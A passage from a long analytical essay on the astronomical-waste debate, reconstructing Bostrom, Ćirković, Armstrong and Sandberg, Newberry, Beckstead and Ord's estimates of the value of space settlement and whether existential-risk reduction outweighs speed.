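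The nightwatchmen might enforce bad rules for ever, and a flaw common to all of them would endanger every colony at once. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. Delaying launches would at least leave time to find out whether such guarantees are possible.

Existing law offers much less. According to Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids "national appropriation" and the stationing of weapons of mass destruction in space, and binds 112 countries, including all the main spacefaring ones. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* recounts that the treaty also declares the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". But it leaves unclear which private uses of space resources are allowed, and the United States takes a permissive view.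 Henry Hertzfeld, then director of the Space Policy Institute, said at an event covered by Broadband Breakfast that the absence of sovereignty in space does not rule out property rights, and that treaties do not enforce themselves. The stricter Moon Agreement of 1979 has only 17 ratifications, and Saudi Arabia has left it.

Even a strict reading of the 1967 treaty might not cover the behaviour Hanson described. Settlers who strip an asteroid for fuel and fly on have not clearly appropriated territory, and the treaty sets no limit on how fast they may go or how much they may burn. Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. It thinks the clause might meet little resistance while hardly anyone expects to make the journey.

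## 2003: Bostrom's argument that safety outweighs speed

Hanson's settlers hurry to beat one another. A civilisation without rivals might also have reason to hurry, because starlight is wasted until someone uses it. Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced an online discussion that opened with two papers on this loss, one by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, and the other Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which the journal *Utilitas* published the following year. Both men tried to calculate how much a late start would waste, and they drew very different advice from the answer.

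### Ćirković's estimate

In *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, Ćirković (2002) imagined a civilisation whose astronomers believe that life in their universe can go on for ever, so nobody feels any need to settle space quickly. Then new observations show that the expansion of their universe is accelerating, which limits what they can ever reach and use, and settlement becomes urgent. He thought humanity was going through a milder version of the same discovery.

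To find out what humanity was losing, he looked at the Local Supercluster, also called the Virgo Supercluster, which is the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Its starlight escapes into space and spreads out until it can no longer do any work. Physicists describe this as a rise in entropy. Ćirković treated the rise as lost information, which a civilisation could have processed if it had caught the light in time. He gives the full formula in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of the paper, and it can be rebuilt in five steps:

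1. In a century, stars with the combined brightness of 10¹² Suns give off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ joules.
2. The least energy that can process one bit of information is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, this is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.
3. Dividing the energy by this minimum gives about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits.
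4. If the civilisation's computers can use only a tenth of the energy, 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits remain.
5. Ćirković took the complexity of a human being to be 10²³ bits, a figure from Dyson. Dividing by it gives 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lives lost for each century of delay.

He regarded the result as a low estimate. The supercluster is probably a few times brighter than he assumed, and he left out other sources of entropy, such as black hole formation.

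Bostrom thought the estimate was far too high for a lower bound. He objected that it assumed all the lost entropy could be put to productive use, although no known technology comes close to this. Ćirković had in fact assumed that only a tenth would be used. The objection still holds, because a computer that needs only ten times the physical minimum for each bit is far beyond anything engineers know how to build.

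A more basic problem is that dividing by Dyson's 10²³ bits in the last step gives seconds of experience, not lifetimes. Dyson derived that number from the heat a human body gives off during one moment of consciousness, which he took to last about a second. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so 5 × 10⁴⁶ such moments make up only about 1.6 × 10³⁷ hundred-year lives. With this correction, Ćirković's estimate is slightly lower than the larger of Bostrom's two.

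### Bostrom's two counts

Bostrom started from the number of stars in the supercluster, roughly 10¹³. His digital count assumes that people could live as computer simulations. He used Robert Bradbury's estimate that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, and Bostrom thought that simulating its surroundings in enough detail would not add much. His biological count assumes ordinary humans, about 10 billion around an average star.

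| | Digital count | Biological count |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star at any one time | 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People in the supercluster at any one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

The number of people alive at once equals the number of lives per century if each life lasts about a hundred years. Bostrom rounds the digital figure to 10²⁹ lives per second and gives the biological figure as more than 10¹³.

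For the digital count, Bostrom assumes much less efficient computers than Ćirković does. If a star as bright as the Sun powers 10⁴² operations per second, each operation uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, some 15 million times the minimum in Ćirković's second step.

Neither Bostrom nor Ćirković needed to limit his count to the supercluster. Ćirković did so because he mistakenly thought gravity held it together. The mistake matters little here because most of the supercluster's galaxies lie within some tens of millions of light-years, so settlers could arrive long before the expansion carried them out of reach. Bostrom knew that the supercluster holds only a small part of what people might settle, and later authors have counted far more stars.

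### From speed to safety

These numbers seem to make speed the most important goal. Even on the biological count, bringing settlement forward by one second would add far more lives than the roughly 120 billion people born so far. Bostrom observes that few other philanthropic causes could match that benefit.

He then argues that this conclusion is mistaken, because an existential catastrophe could prevent settlement altogether. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people alive today could realistically hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades. He writes that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should therefore make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

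Ćirković had also considered existential risk, but as one more reason to hurry. A civilisation that has not yet spread into space is easier to destroy, so he thought that waiting would increase the danger as well as waste starlight. He warned that too cautious an approach to settlement might lose a "substantial fraction" of all the experience humanity could have had, and might already have done so. The lost starlight alone cannot justify that warning, because if the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, a century of delay loses one part in ten million, and losing even 1% would take ten million years. Bostrom shows that safety should take priority over speed when the two conflict, but he does not settle whether moving faster makes humanity safer.

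### The assumption behind ten million years

Bostrom does not show how he arrived at 10 million years, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. If a settled civilisation would last a billion years, each equally valuable, and a late start would not postpone the end, then a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the future's value. A catastrophe loses all of it, so one percentage point of catastrophe risk also loses 1% in expectation.

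As before, the comparison does not depend on the number of lives. One per cent of the future is 10⁴³ lives on the digital count and 10²⁸ on the biological one. On either count, this equals the loss from 10 million years of delay.

Bostrom probably wrote "over" 10 million because galaxies last longer than a billion years. The figure can also exceed 10 million because delay causes a loss only if humanity survives to settle space, so an added percentage point justifies a longer delay when survival is less likely. With the formula from the opening section, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% justifies a delay of about 12.3 million years, and raising it from 50% to 51% justifies 19.6 million.

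A one-year delay loses one part in a billion. If the chance of survival is 80%, the delay breaks even if it reduces risk by 0.00000008 percentage points, or slightly less than one in a billion. This figure is five times the one based on Ord's estimate of how fast the affectable universe is shrinking.

The billion-year estimate could be far too high without reversing the conclusion. If settled civilisation lasted only a million years, raising the chance of success from 80% to 81% would still justify a delay of about 12,000 years. If it lasted a thousand years, the same improvement would justify a delay of only about 12 years, and the priority of safety over speed could reasonably be disputed.

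Treating every year as equally valuable is a simplification too, since settlers need time to spread. Suppose they expand in all directions at a steady speed until a fixed deadline T years after they set out. The number of stars they use after t years grows as t³, and the total value by the deadline grows as T⁴. Losing one year then reduces the total by a fraction of about 4/T instead of 1/T. With a billion years available, the break-even reduction rises fourfold, to 0.00000032 percentage points.

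The deadline matters more, because a year's delay would lose nothing if resources did not decay and civilisation also ended a year later. Starlight that nobody collects is lost, but matter that no star is burning stays usable for much longer.

The wiki entry on the EA Forum takes a cruder approach. It argues that because the cosmos has existed for about 10 billion years, it would be surprising if natural processes were destroying much more than one part in 10 billion of its value each year, and it adds that the observations seem to fit. This argument is loose, because an old universe can still be losing its useful resources quickly. The resulting break-even reduction is 0.000000008 percentage points, a tenth of Bostrom's.

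### What happens when the premises change

Bostrom's argument assumes less about ethics than his talk of utilitarians suggests. He allows wellbeing to consist of things other than pleasure or satisfied desires, such as friendship, noble character and the appreciation of beauty. He does require a significant part of value to be aggregative, which means that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist. His conclusion would still follow if another part of what is good, such as diversity, grew more slowly as the population increased.

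A less aggregative view usually makes delay look better. Suppose value grew only with the square root of the number of lives. Losing a billionth of the lives would then mean losing only half a billionth of the value, and the break-even reduction would also halve. But a future with a trillion times as many people would be only a million times as valuable, so present-day causes could more easily compete with both speed and safety.

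Bostrom understates how much discounting matters. He says that "some degree" of it would leave his conclusion unchanged, but at a constant rate of 1% a year, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth a delay of only about 15 months. Even at 0.01% a year, it is worth just 124 years. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years holds only if the discount rate is no more than about one part in a billion a year. At the higher rates, safety could still outweigh speed in most practical choices, but it would not do so automatically. Many utilitarians reject discounting altogether, though Bostrom notes in a footnote that they may find this hard to sustain if their actions could affect infinitely many people, a possibility he sets aside.

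He also assumes that future lives would be worth living. He reasons that most people think their own lives are, and that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. A 2007 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog considered the Malthusian objection that population might grow until life was barely worth living. Its author, Peter, replied that the risk of this would have to be well above 50% to change priorities much. That seems right if such lives are worth roughly nothing, because a 50% chance of a worthless future halves both the expected value of success and the loss from delay. But if future lives were miserable enough to make the expected value of settlement negative, delay would be a benefit and greater safety would make things worse, so the break-even calculation would no longer make sense.

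Finally, people must be able to change the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were fixed, caution would achieve nothing, and the enormous number of lives lost per second of delay would again be a reason for speed. Bostrom claims that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. This is an overstatement, because the benefit of earlier settlement can outweigh a small enough increase in risk. A project that brings settlement forward by ten years and raises the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion would still do more good than harm.

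### If only people alive today count

Bostrom treats person-affecting views separately. Such a view could in principle include future people who will exist anyway, but he argues that almost any significant action changes which sperm meets which egg, and so changes who is born. Our choices therefore hardly ever make a particular future person better or worse off. That leaves the people who are already alive, for whom extinction is bad because of what they would lose.

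Suppose first that no one alive in 2003 would live long enough to benefit from settling space. Bostrom estimates that extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in all. He puts this in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. A rough calculation supports the comparison. One percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 2.4 billion years of life. In the early 2000s, about ten million children under five died every year. At 60 years lost per child, four years of those deaths add up to the same loss. On these assumptions, reducing existential risk is very important but does not override everything else.

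The result changes if some people alive today might live to see space settled. Bostrom thought that researchers might learn to stop ageing, or that a "singularity", a sudden leap in technology, might happen within a natural lifetime. Because technological forecasts have been so poor, he considered it unwise to put the chance below 1%. Survivors might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds, and a 1% chance of that could be worth more to someone alive today than the decades they would otherwise have left.

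Much depends on whether extra resources keep making people better off. Bostrom points out that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he argues that future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, whose value need not level off in the same way.

If it does not level off, speed becomes a serious goal. These particular people have to survive, not just humanity, and they can die of old age as well as in a catastrophe. Bostrom does not calculate the trade-off, but a simple example illustrates it. Slightly less than 1% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose the figure is 0.8%, that almost all the value lies in living until the benefits arrive, and that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least about 0.65 percentage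 points.

That is roughly eight million times the figure on the total view. It would also rise with further delay, because the people who count would grow older and nobody would join them. Yet if a year of careful work could cut a 20% risk to 19%, waiting that year would still be right, because the reduction of one point is more than the 0.65 points required. Bostrom returned to this balance in a 2026 paper about when to build superintelligence.

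### Early objections and replies

Nine days after the symposium's announcement, the programmer Hal Finney complained on a mailing list that Bostrom had implicitly assumed the supercluster to be empty. He asked why, if intelligent life can spread so easily, nobody else had already taken it. Finney noted that the Virgo Cluster has 2,500 galaxies within 60 million light-years. Light crosses that distance in a small fraction of the age of the universe, so a civilisation expanding from any of those galaxies should probably have arrived by now, or at least left visible signs. Neither has been observed, so Finney's reasoning gives some support to the assumption he was questioning.

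Bostrom answered the next day that the supercluster was large enough to make his point. Some people think more distant regions are much more likely to be occupied already, and he did not want his argument to depend on those people being wrong.

Later critics mostly accepted that safety matters more than speed but doubted that safety should come before everything else. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) set out the reasoning for giving safety that priority. He began with the premise that humanity's future influence may be vast, which means its future may be enormously valuable, and inferred that making the best of this potential matters most. He then added the premise that some actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount. The argument's conclusion is that the best action is, for the most part, the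 one that reduces existential risk most.

Beckstead disputed the last inference. He argued that better values or institutions might also last and improve the whole future, and that Bostrom had not shown that preventing catastrophe is a more effective use of effort. The objection is serious because, on Bostrom's own billion-year assumption, making every year of the future one millionth better would be worth a thousand years of delay. Extinction is a much bigger problem than a flaw of that size, but working on the smaller problem could still do more good.

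Bostrom replied by email, joking that a philosopher can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best" and reaches "perfect sterility". He also pointed out that getting stuck forever in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He thought the concept most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and conceded that a wide spread of middling futures would require a more complicated calculation. Forethought has since argued that such a sharp division is unlikely.

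In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky found "no obvious analytical flaw" in the claim that a vast future outweighs present concerns, but gave it only limited weight because it relied on speculative predictions about the distant future. He also thought Bostrom was unjustified in concluding "Minimize existential risk!", because even someone who cared enormously about the far future might do more for it by achieving smaller, more certain goods now, as the people who developed the steam engine did.

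The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser told Karnofsky in a conversation that existential risk covers anything that leaves humanity far short of its potential, including permanent economic stagnation. Almost any contribution to human progress might then count as reducing existential risk. This definition makes Bostrom's slogan easier to defend but much less useful, since a donor can no longer use it to choose between supporting economic growth and asteroid defence. Karnofsky's doubts about speculation count most against arguments that the future's size outweighs the good done by a present-day charity, and less against the comparison between speed and safety, where the size cancels out.

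The journalist Dylan Matthews complained that nobody can tell whether a charity reduces the odds of doom by 0.00000000000000001 or by far less. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) agreed that arguments from tiny chances of vast rewards are philosophically shaky, but replied that people worried about AI rarely use such arguments and do not need them.

Large decisions do not require the precision Matthews asked for. If a year's worldwide delay could plausibly cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, that is more than a million times the break-even figure, so the estimate could be wildly wrong without changing the answer. The choice is harder for an individual. If someone's work brings settlement forward by one second, the break-even figure is about one in 40 quadrillion, close to the number Matthews mocked, and nobody can say whether the work raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe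 by so little.

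## 2013 to 2021: How much can be reached and how many minds it could support

In 2003 Bostrom counted the stars of a single supercluster. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), two researchers at the Oxford institute he directed, calculated how many galaxies humanity could reach in all and how much energy the launches would take. *Eternity in six hours* was mainly about why no aliens have turned up, but it used humanity as its example. They concluded that the energy collected from one star in about six hours would be enough to send probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies.

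They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. Here they assume that people can eventually do anything nature already does, and that machines can do any task a person can do.

### Taking Mercury apart

The launches need a lot of power, so the first job is to surround the Sun with solar collectors, a looser version of Dyson's shell. Mercury would supply the metal. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, and a tenth of that energy is used to throw material into space. Turning half of the material into new collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.

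On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors can launch enough material in five years to build about 670 more square kilometres. Six rounds of this would cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance with mirrors half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, most of it in the last four. Because the growth is exponential, the total time depends little on the details. If every round took ten times as long, the work would still take only about three centuries.

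### Launching and stopping

Fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns would accelerate the probes, which then need to carry fuel only for stopping. Stopping is still the hard part. If m₀ is a rocket's mass before braking and m₁ its mass afterwards, then

m₀/m₁ = exp(artanh(v/c) / u),

where v is the probe's speed, c is the speed of light and u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. For nuclear fusion u is about 0.084, so stopping a 30-gram payload from 80% of light speed takes a probe of about 14 tonnes. From 99% of light speed it would take more than a billion tonnes. Only antimatter makes the highest speed practical.

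The payload is a machine that copies itself from whatever raw material it finds. An acorn weighing one gram does something similar, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow 30 grams for the machine. Nobody has designed one that light. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne self-copying probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

At these speeds a grain of dust can destroy a probe. The calculation assumes a probe that folds up to a cross-section of one square centimetre and can survive a hand grenade. The senders aim several probes at each galaxy to make sure that one arrives.

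| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Greatest distance (billion light-years) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to power all launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with a 500-tonne payload | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

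The six hours in the title is the figure for the fusion probes. Their total kinetic energy equals one hour of the Sun's output, and losses in collecting the energy and launching the probes raise the energy needed to six hours of output.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable parts of the design. Their own formulas suggest that the plan would still work with less efficient rockets. If fission rockets extracted 50% of the theoretical energy instead of 90%, each probe would be about a hundred times heavier and the launches would take two days instead of half an hour.

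Dust is a bigger problem, because the number of probes needed grows exponentially with its density. At ten times the assumed density, each of the farthest galaxies would need about 700 trillion antimatter probes. Armstrong and Sandberg seem too pessimistic in saying that even leaving the Local Group would then be problematic, because the slower fusion probes can survive bigger grains and about a thousand per galaxy would be enough. Launching that many would take about four months instead of six hours.

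### Why Ord counts more galaxies

Ord's affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, nearly five times as many as the antimatter probes can reach. Light is 1% faster than those probes, so the difference in speed explains very little of the gap.

More than half of the difference between the two counts of reachable galaxies comes from their estimates of how densely galaxies fill space. Armstrong and Sandberg use an estimate equivalent to about 0.0004 "bright" galaxies in a cube a million light-years on each side. Ord uses a later estimate of 0.0009 and rounds his total up.

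Most of the rest comes from coasting. As space expands, a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord instead considers craft that keep up their speed, by continuous thrust or by stopping along the way and launching again. At 99% of light speed, such a craft could travel 16.3 billion light-years instead of 13.3 billion, and a sphere of that radius has 1.8 times the volume. Slower craft lose more by coasting. At 50% of light speed, coasting roughly halves the distance and cuts the volume to less than an eighth.

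The volume of space that a craft can reach at a steady speed is proportional to the cube of that speed. Doubling the speed therefore brings eight times as many galaxies within reach, and ships limited to 10% of light speed can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as light can. Coasting probes gain even more from speed. Going from 50% to 99% of light speed lets them reach 36 times as many galaxies, compared with about eight times for steady craft.

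Waiting for better ships can therefore increase the volume that can be reached. Raising a steady speed from 80% to 81% of light speed adds almost 4% to that volume, which makes up for nearly 200 million years of delay at Ord's rate of loss. If a year's delay made ships faster by one part in 15 billion, the break-even risk reduction would be zero.

The larger reach may have a drawback. Craft that keep stopping to launch again go through many generations of colonies, and Hanson expected selection over many generations to favour settlers who use up all their resources for speed. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes go straight to each galaxy and from there to its stars, so they reach nearly every star in two or three generations.

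### What the galaxies contain

Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. Dark energy makes up 69% of the region's total mass-energy of about 10⁷⁰ joules, and nobody knows whether anyone could extract it. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which people have little idea how to use, or plasma spread very thinly between the galaxies.

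Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their own mass as light, which is less than 0.001% of all mass.

Black holes could extract much more energy from matter than stars do. Matter falling towards a black hole forms a disc, and friction heats the disc until it shines. Ord gives the yield as 5.7% of the matter's rest mass, at least 57 times the yield from stars, and a rapidly spinning black hole could release up to about 40%. Nobody has worked out how to generate power this way on the scale of a galaxy.

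If settlers could get most of their energy by dropping matter into black holes, delay would waste less of it. A star that has burnt its hydrogen still has nearly all its mass, so settlers who arrived late could still use it. Suppose a year's delay wastes a billionth of all starlight, as in Bostrom's billion-year calculation. With black holes as the main source, that is less than one part in 57 billion of the usable energy. Counting only wasted starlight, the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay then falls from 0.00000008 percentage points to about 0.0000000014. But delay also puts whole galaxies out of reach, which keeps the overall figure at about 0.000000016.

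Late arrival is normal on this scale. Even at the speed of light, settlers would need 30 billion years to get to half the reachable galaxies, and by then every Sun-like star shining today will have burnt out.

### From stars to lives

Bostrom revised his count in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted on the forum LessWrong as *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. He estimated that about 10²⁰ stars are within reach at 99% of light speed, and about 10¹⁸ at 50%.

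To estimate how many biological people could live, Bostrom supposed that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each planet is home to a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives per planet, and 10¹⁹ planets give 10³⁵ lives. He thought this estimate was far too low, because settlers could live in O'Neill's rotating cylinders as well as on planets.

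For digital people, he supposed that collectors around a star like the Sun supply 10²⁶ watts. Computers working close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy per bit in Ćirković's calculation, could perform 10⁴⁷ operations a second, 100,000 times his 2003 figure. He took a typical star to shine for 10¹⁸ seconds, and an emulated human brain to need 10²⁷ operations for a hundred years of experience. The total is then

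10²⁰ stars × 10⁴⁷ operations a second × 10¹⁸ seconds ÷ 10²⁷ operations per life = 10⁵⁸ lives.

This fits the inventory above only if settlers waste almost nothing. It requires 10⁴⁴ joules from each star, and converting 0.1% of an average star's mass to energy yields about 9 × 10⁴³ joules.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated that if humanity lasts another million years, with 11 billion lives in each century, there will be at least 100 trillion more people even if nobody leaves Earth. The Sun gives out about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, so he multiplied the population by that factor to get 2 × 10¹⁹ people for the whole solar system. For digital people, he assumed that each would use 20 watts, the power of a human brain, and that together they would use 1% of the sunlight. Across the affectable universe, this gives about 10⁵⁴ digital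 lives.

Newberry's paper is a working draft, and some of the numbers are wrong. Multiplying 2 × 10¹⁹ people by the 100 billion stars of the Milky Way gives 2 × 10³⁰, but Newberry has 10²⁵. This error also affects his estimate of 10⁴⁵ biological lives for the affectable universe. He also assumes that every star shines as brightly as the Sun for about a trillion years, which gives more than a hundred times as much light as stars will ever emit. In his estimate of digital lives, this overestimate happens to cancel out his cautious 1%.

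Newberry's headline figure, an expected 10³⁰ lives, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10⁵⁴ lives gives an expected 10⁴⁵. He also describes an extreme sceptic, who assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to settling the solar system and no chance to going further. He reports 10²⁸ expected lives on this view, but the inputs multiply to about 10²³, which is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

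A third estimate, Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, uses Bostrom's 2003 figure of 10⁴² operations a second per star. It gives about 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² hundred-year lives.

The table shows how far each assumption moves the total when the others stay fixed.

| Assumption | Low | High | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where biological people live | Earth, for a million years | Solar system, for 2.5 billion years | 13 |
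| Biological people per star | A billion at one star in ten | As many as all the starlight can feed | 11 |
| Galaxies settled | Local Group | Affectable universe | 9 |
| Kind of person | Biological, fed by sunlight | Digital, using 20 watts | 6 |
| Power per digital person | 20 watts | 0.0003 watts, as in Bostrom's estimate | 5 |
| Steady speed of ships | 10% of light speed | Nearly light speed | 3 |
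| Stars in the affectable universe | 10²¹ | 10²³ | 2 |
| Share of starlight used | 1% | All of it | 2 |
| Source of energy | Starlight | Black holes | 2 |
| Probes at 50% of light speed | Coasting | Steady speed | 1 |
| Galaxies per cubic million light-years | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.4 |

Digital minds account for only about half of the 23 powers of ten between 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸. About 11 come from using all of a star's light instead of the surface of an occasional planet, and biological people living in cylinders could do that too. Another 11 come from digital people needing less energy, and the rest from a longer period of settlement.

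None of these powers of ten directly affects the choice between speed and safety, where the size of the future cancels out.

### Would the probes work?

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) call the plan for replicating probes a striking example of exploratory engineering, but complain that almost nobody studies how hard such technologies would be to develop. They think such work can show that a plausible route exists, given enough resources, but not when anyone will complete it. They defend the method with a list of successes, but admit that they chose these to make their point and that the failures might weaken their case. They also cite Damon Binder's calculation that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its solar power in weeks. If that is right, five years for each round of collectors at Mercury looks like a cautious estimate.

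The 30-gram payload makes little difference to how much can be reached, even though it looks like the most extreme assumption. With the 500-tonne payload, the slowest launch programme would take 11,400 years. At Ord's rate, that delay would put about one part in 440,000 of the affectable universe out of reach.

Durability is a more serious worry. After billions of years in space, a probe would have to restart, brake, find an asteroid and build a factory there. Newberry cites the two Voyager spacecraft as evidence that interstellar travel is possible. They left Earth in 1977, and Voyager 1 is moving at about 17 kilometres a second, while escaping the Milky Way from here takes about 600 kilometres a second. The Voyagers are weak evidence about journeys millions of times longer, so it would be reasonable to give intergalactic settlement a much lower probability than settlement of the nearer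 stars.

If probes can never cross between groups of galaxies, the total falls by a factor of about a billion. Delay would then waste less, because the galaxies of the Local Group are not drifting out of reach and the only loss would be the fuel their stars burn in the meantime.

### How much power a mind needs

Each of Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives uses about a million joules for a hundred years of experience, roughly the energy in a small bar of chocolate. A human brain uses about 60,000 times as much over the same period.

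Nobody knows whether a computer could be that efficient, partly because nobody knows how much computation a mind requires. Arbital's estimate is 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations a second per synapse, though the article calls it doubtful that 100 operations a second could faithfully simulate a synapse. Bostrom allows about 30 times as much computation per mind. If a synapse needed a million operations a second, his estimate of how many minds could be supported would fall by a factor of between 100 and 1,000.

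The estimate could also be too low, because the Landauer limit applies to erasing information and a reversible computer would avoid most erasures. One commenter on *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, another LessWrong post, objected that engineers might well build such computers before they could build collectors as cold as the post assumes. Bostrom also gives reversible computing and waiting for the universe to cool as reasons to treat 10⁵⁸ as a lower bound.

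### Would digital minds feel anything?

Bostrom stipulates that his emulated people live rich and happy lives. Newberry relies on surveys in which most experts expected AI to match human workers eventually, but he concedes that such an AI need not be a person in the moral sense.

Recent evidence does little to settle whether AI systems can feel. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 7, 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a small set of neural patterns in their model Claude that serve as a shared workspace for thoughts it can report and reason with. The researchers argued that this suggests "access consciousness", meaning that information is available for reasoning and speech. A system could have that without feeling anything, and on most views a life without feeling cannot go well or badly for whoever lives it.

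Counting lives may also be the wrong way to measure a digital population. A commenter on the LessWrong reprint pointed out that digital beings might be copyable and practically immortal, or might live in swarms without clear individuals. In that case, the figure of 10⁵⁸ human lives would measure only computing power.

Doubt about whether digital minds are conscious has little effect on the expected number of lives. If there is only a 1% chance that they feel anything, the expected number falls from 10⁵⁸ to 10⁵⁶. But the doubt changes what counts as success. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, its successors will be digital, and there is an even chance that they will feel nothing. The probability of a future with any value in it is then 40%, and the break-even risk reduction halves to 0.000000008 percentage points. Spending a year finding out whether digital minds are conscious,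 before filling galaxies with them, could easily add more expected value than the delay would lose.

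## 2013 to 2026: Arriving sooner, going somewhere better, or surviving

If people spend a year finding out whether digital minds are conscious, they settle space a year later and may be no more likely to survive, but their future is better if they do survive. Bostrom's 2003 comparison of speed with safety largely left out this kind of benefit. Philosophers have since tried to work out how it compares with the benefits of speed and safety.

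### Beckstead's three kinds of benefit

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) divided the good that an action does into three kinds. Curing a child's blindness gives that child a better life, which is a proximate benefit. The child may also grow up to be a more productive worker, so that the economy develops slightly sooner, which Beckstead calls speeding up development. The third kind of benefit comes from a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is rather than how soon it arrives.

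Thomas Edison mainly changed when the light bulb was invented, since somebody else would have invented it later. The framers of the US Constitution changed the trajectory, because they could easily have written a different document and the one they wrote is now hard to alter. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, and losing a well-loved species of dolphin would be a very small one.

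To compare these benefits, Beckstead made a rough estimate of how long humanity might last. He gave it at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. That gives an expected future of 10 billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years. Making this century go twice as well would add the equivalent of 100 years, and he thought people could speed up development by decades at best.

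If a year's head start is worth one average year out of an expected 10 billion, the break-even risk reduction is 0.00000001 percentage points, close to the figure based on Ord's shrinking universe. Most of the expected 10 billion years come from the small chance that humanity lasts 100 trillion years. If humanity could last no more than a billion years, the expected future would be 10 million years and the break-even figure would be a thousand times higher.

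Beckstead thought speed could still matter because it might affect risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of war between nuclear powers this century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. If humanity got through the century's development in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of war might fall by a hundredth. Multiplying the four numbers gives a fall in extinction risk of one in 100 million. That is worth 100 expected years, a hundred times the direct benefit of arriving a year early.

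He admitted that someone else could do a similar calculation and find that going faster loses 100 expected years. He only thought the effects were unlikely to cancel out. If they don't, the direct loss from a year's delay matters much less than whether faster development raises or lowers risk. Economists have since modelled that question.

Beckstead ranked reducing existential risk above speed, but he thought smaller trajectory changes might be easier to achieve, as he also argued in his critique of Bostrom. He was vague about how to achieve them. He wrote that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, so the best way to produce good trajectory changes may be indirect, through better education, science and political systems. An advantage of working on existential risk is that it requires very little knowledge of the far future.

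The ranking also depends on guesses about which effects will last. Beckstead wrote that he had come to consider suffering on factory farms much less important relative to other problems, because he believed ending it would do little to shape the far future. If how people treat animals now affects how their descendants treat other kinds of minds, that judgement could be badly wrong.

### The area under a curve

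Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, made these comparisons mathematical. Let v(t) be the value humanity achieves per year at time t, and let T be the time when its future ends. The value of the whole future is

V = ∫ v(t) dt, taken from now to T, which equals v̄T,
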